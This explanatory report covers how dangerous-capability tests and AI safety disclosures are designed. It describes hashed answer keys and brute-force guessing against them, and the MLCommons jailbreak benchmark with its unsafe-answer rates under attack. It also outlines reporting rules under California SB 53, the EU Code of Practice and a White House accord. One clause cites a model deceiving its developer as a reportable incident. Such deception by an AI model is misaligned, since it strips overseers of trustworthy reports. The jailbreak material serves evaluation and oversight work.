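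Several experts write questions, hash their answers, and then try to answer one another's questions. An organiser keeps only the questions on which the experts' hashes agree, and never needs to see the answers.

An attacker can still guess, so questions need obscure answers. Bricman suggests a hash function so slow that an ordinary processor core needs about a minute for each guess. Trying both answers to a yes-or-no question would take two minutes. Trying a list of 10,000 known chemicals would take a week on one core but less than two hours on 100. Bricman acknowledges that a model that knows a little about the subject could shorten the search by trying the most likely answers first.

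They also need answers that experts would all write identically, because changing a single character changes the hash. The name of a chemical might work, but an explanation of why an experiment failed would not, so the method can't cover much of the practical knowledge that makes a model dangerous. Outsiders also can't check the answer key for mistakes.

Hashing makes a test safer to publish but barely changes the incentives. Any developer can still calculate its own score and choose whether to advertise a high one or keep it secret. It can also hire experts to answer the public questions and train its model on their answers.

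The industry consortium MLCommons instead restricts access to the evidence behind its scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks. The paper publishes scores and describes the methods in general terms, but only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the attack prompts, templates and code. Across all the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one.

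One finding shows why someone outside the project should see the evidence. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. According to Maple and colleagues, these models might be robust, but they might also have misunderstood the altered requests, or the automated judges might have made mistakes. Readers can't tell which from the totals alone, but an auditor with the prompts and answers could investigate.

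The same split would be useful for a test of dangerous capabilities if the public part were a count or an average and only auditors saw the scores of named models. Developers would then have little to advertise, and auditors could check whether the testers had tried hard enough to get each model's best performance. The test shouldn't include a public set of practice prompts, as MLCommons' general safety benchmark does, because practice tasks for a hacking test would be training material for a dangerous skill.

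### What developers must publish or report

Current rules combine public summaries with private reports. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places most of its duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union regulates large AI models through the AI Act, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight in the White House accord of September 2026.

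| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Danger thresholds; summaries of risk assessments and their results when a model is deployed | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of safety reports, where necessary | A safety report before a model goes on the market; serious incidents, in some cases within 2 or 5 days |
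| White House accord | A plan and timetable for safety controls | Reviews by an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |

None of these calls for developers to publish a ranking. California's law comes closest to requiring threshold reports, because developers must describe the thresholds they use and summarise what they found. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This makes it harder for developers to cite security when they are merely reluctant to publish.

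California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule could apply to a company that exaggerates a danger for publicity as well as to one that plays it down. It would be harder to use against a company that honestly reports the result of a weak test.

The law's confidential reporting rules have a gap, because discovering that an unreleased model has a new dangerous skill doesn't by itself count as a "critical safety incident". The term broadly covers cases where a model has already caused serious harm, where intruders have stolen or altered its weights and someone has been hurt, or where the model has deceived its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk. The state might learn of a new skill only from the next summary of internal risks, up to three months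 later. The incident rules probably wouldn't have required Anthropic and OpenAI to report their cryptographic findings either.

California's Office of Emergency Services keeps the summaries of internal risks confidential, and the public can't request them under the state's records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Readers will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developers had them.

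In Europe, developers send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report on how they identified and reduced a model's risks. The report is due before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The legal site LexBlog notes that they publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "as necessary". Rivals may therefore learn very little of what developers tell the regulator.

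The EU's rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Such powers could tempt developers to run weak tests, but Charnock and colleagues report that the code requires companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. Developers can also comply with the rules without signing the code. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the state's rules.

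The White House accord also relies on auditors, but it had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce its plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits or publishing the findings.
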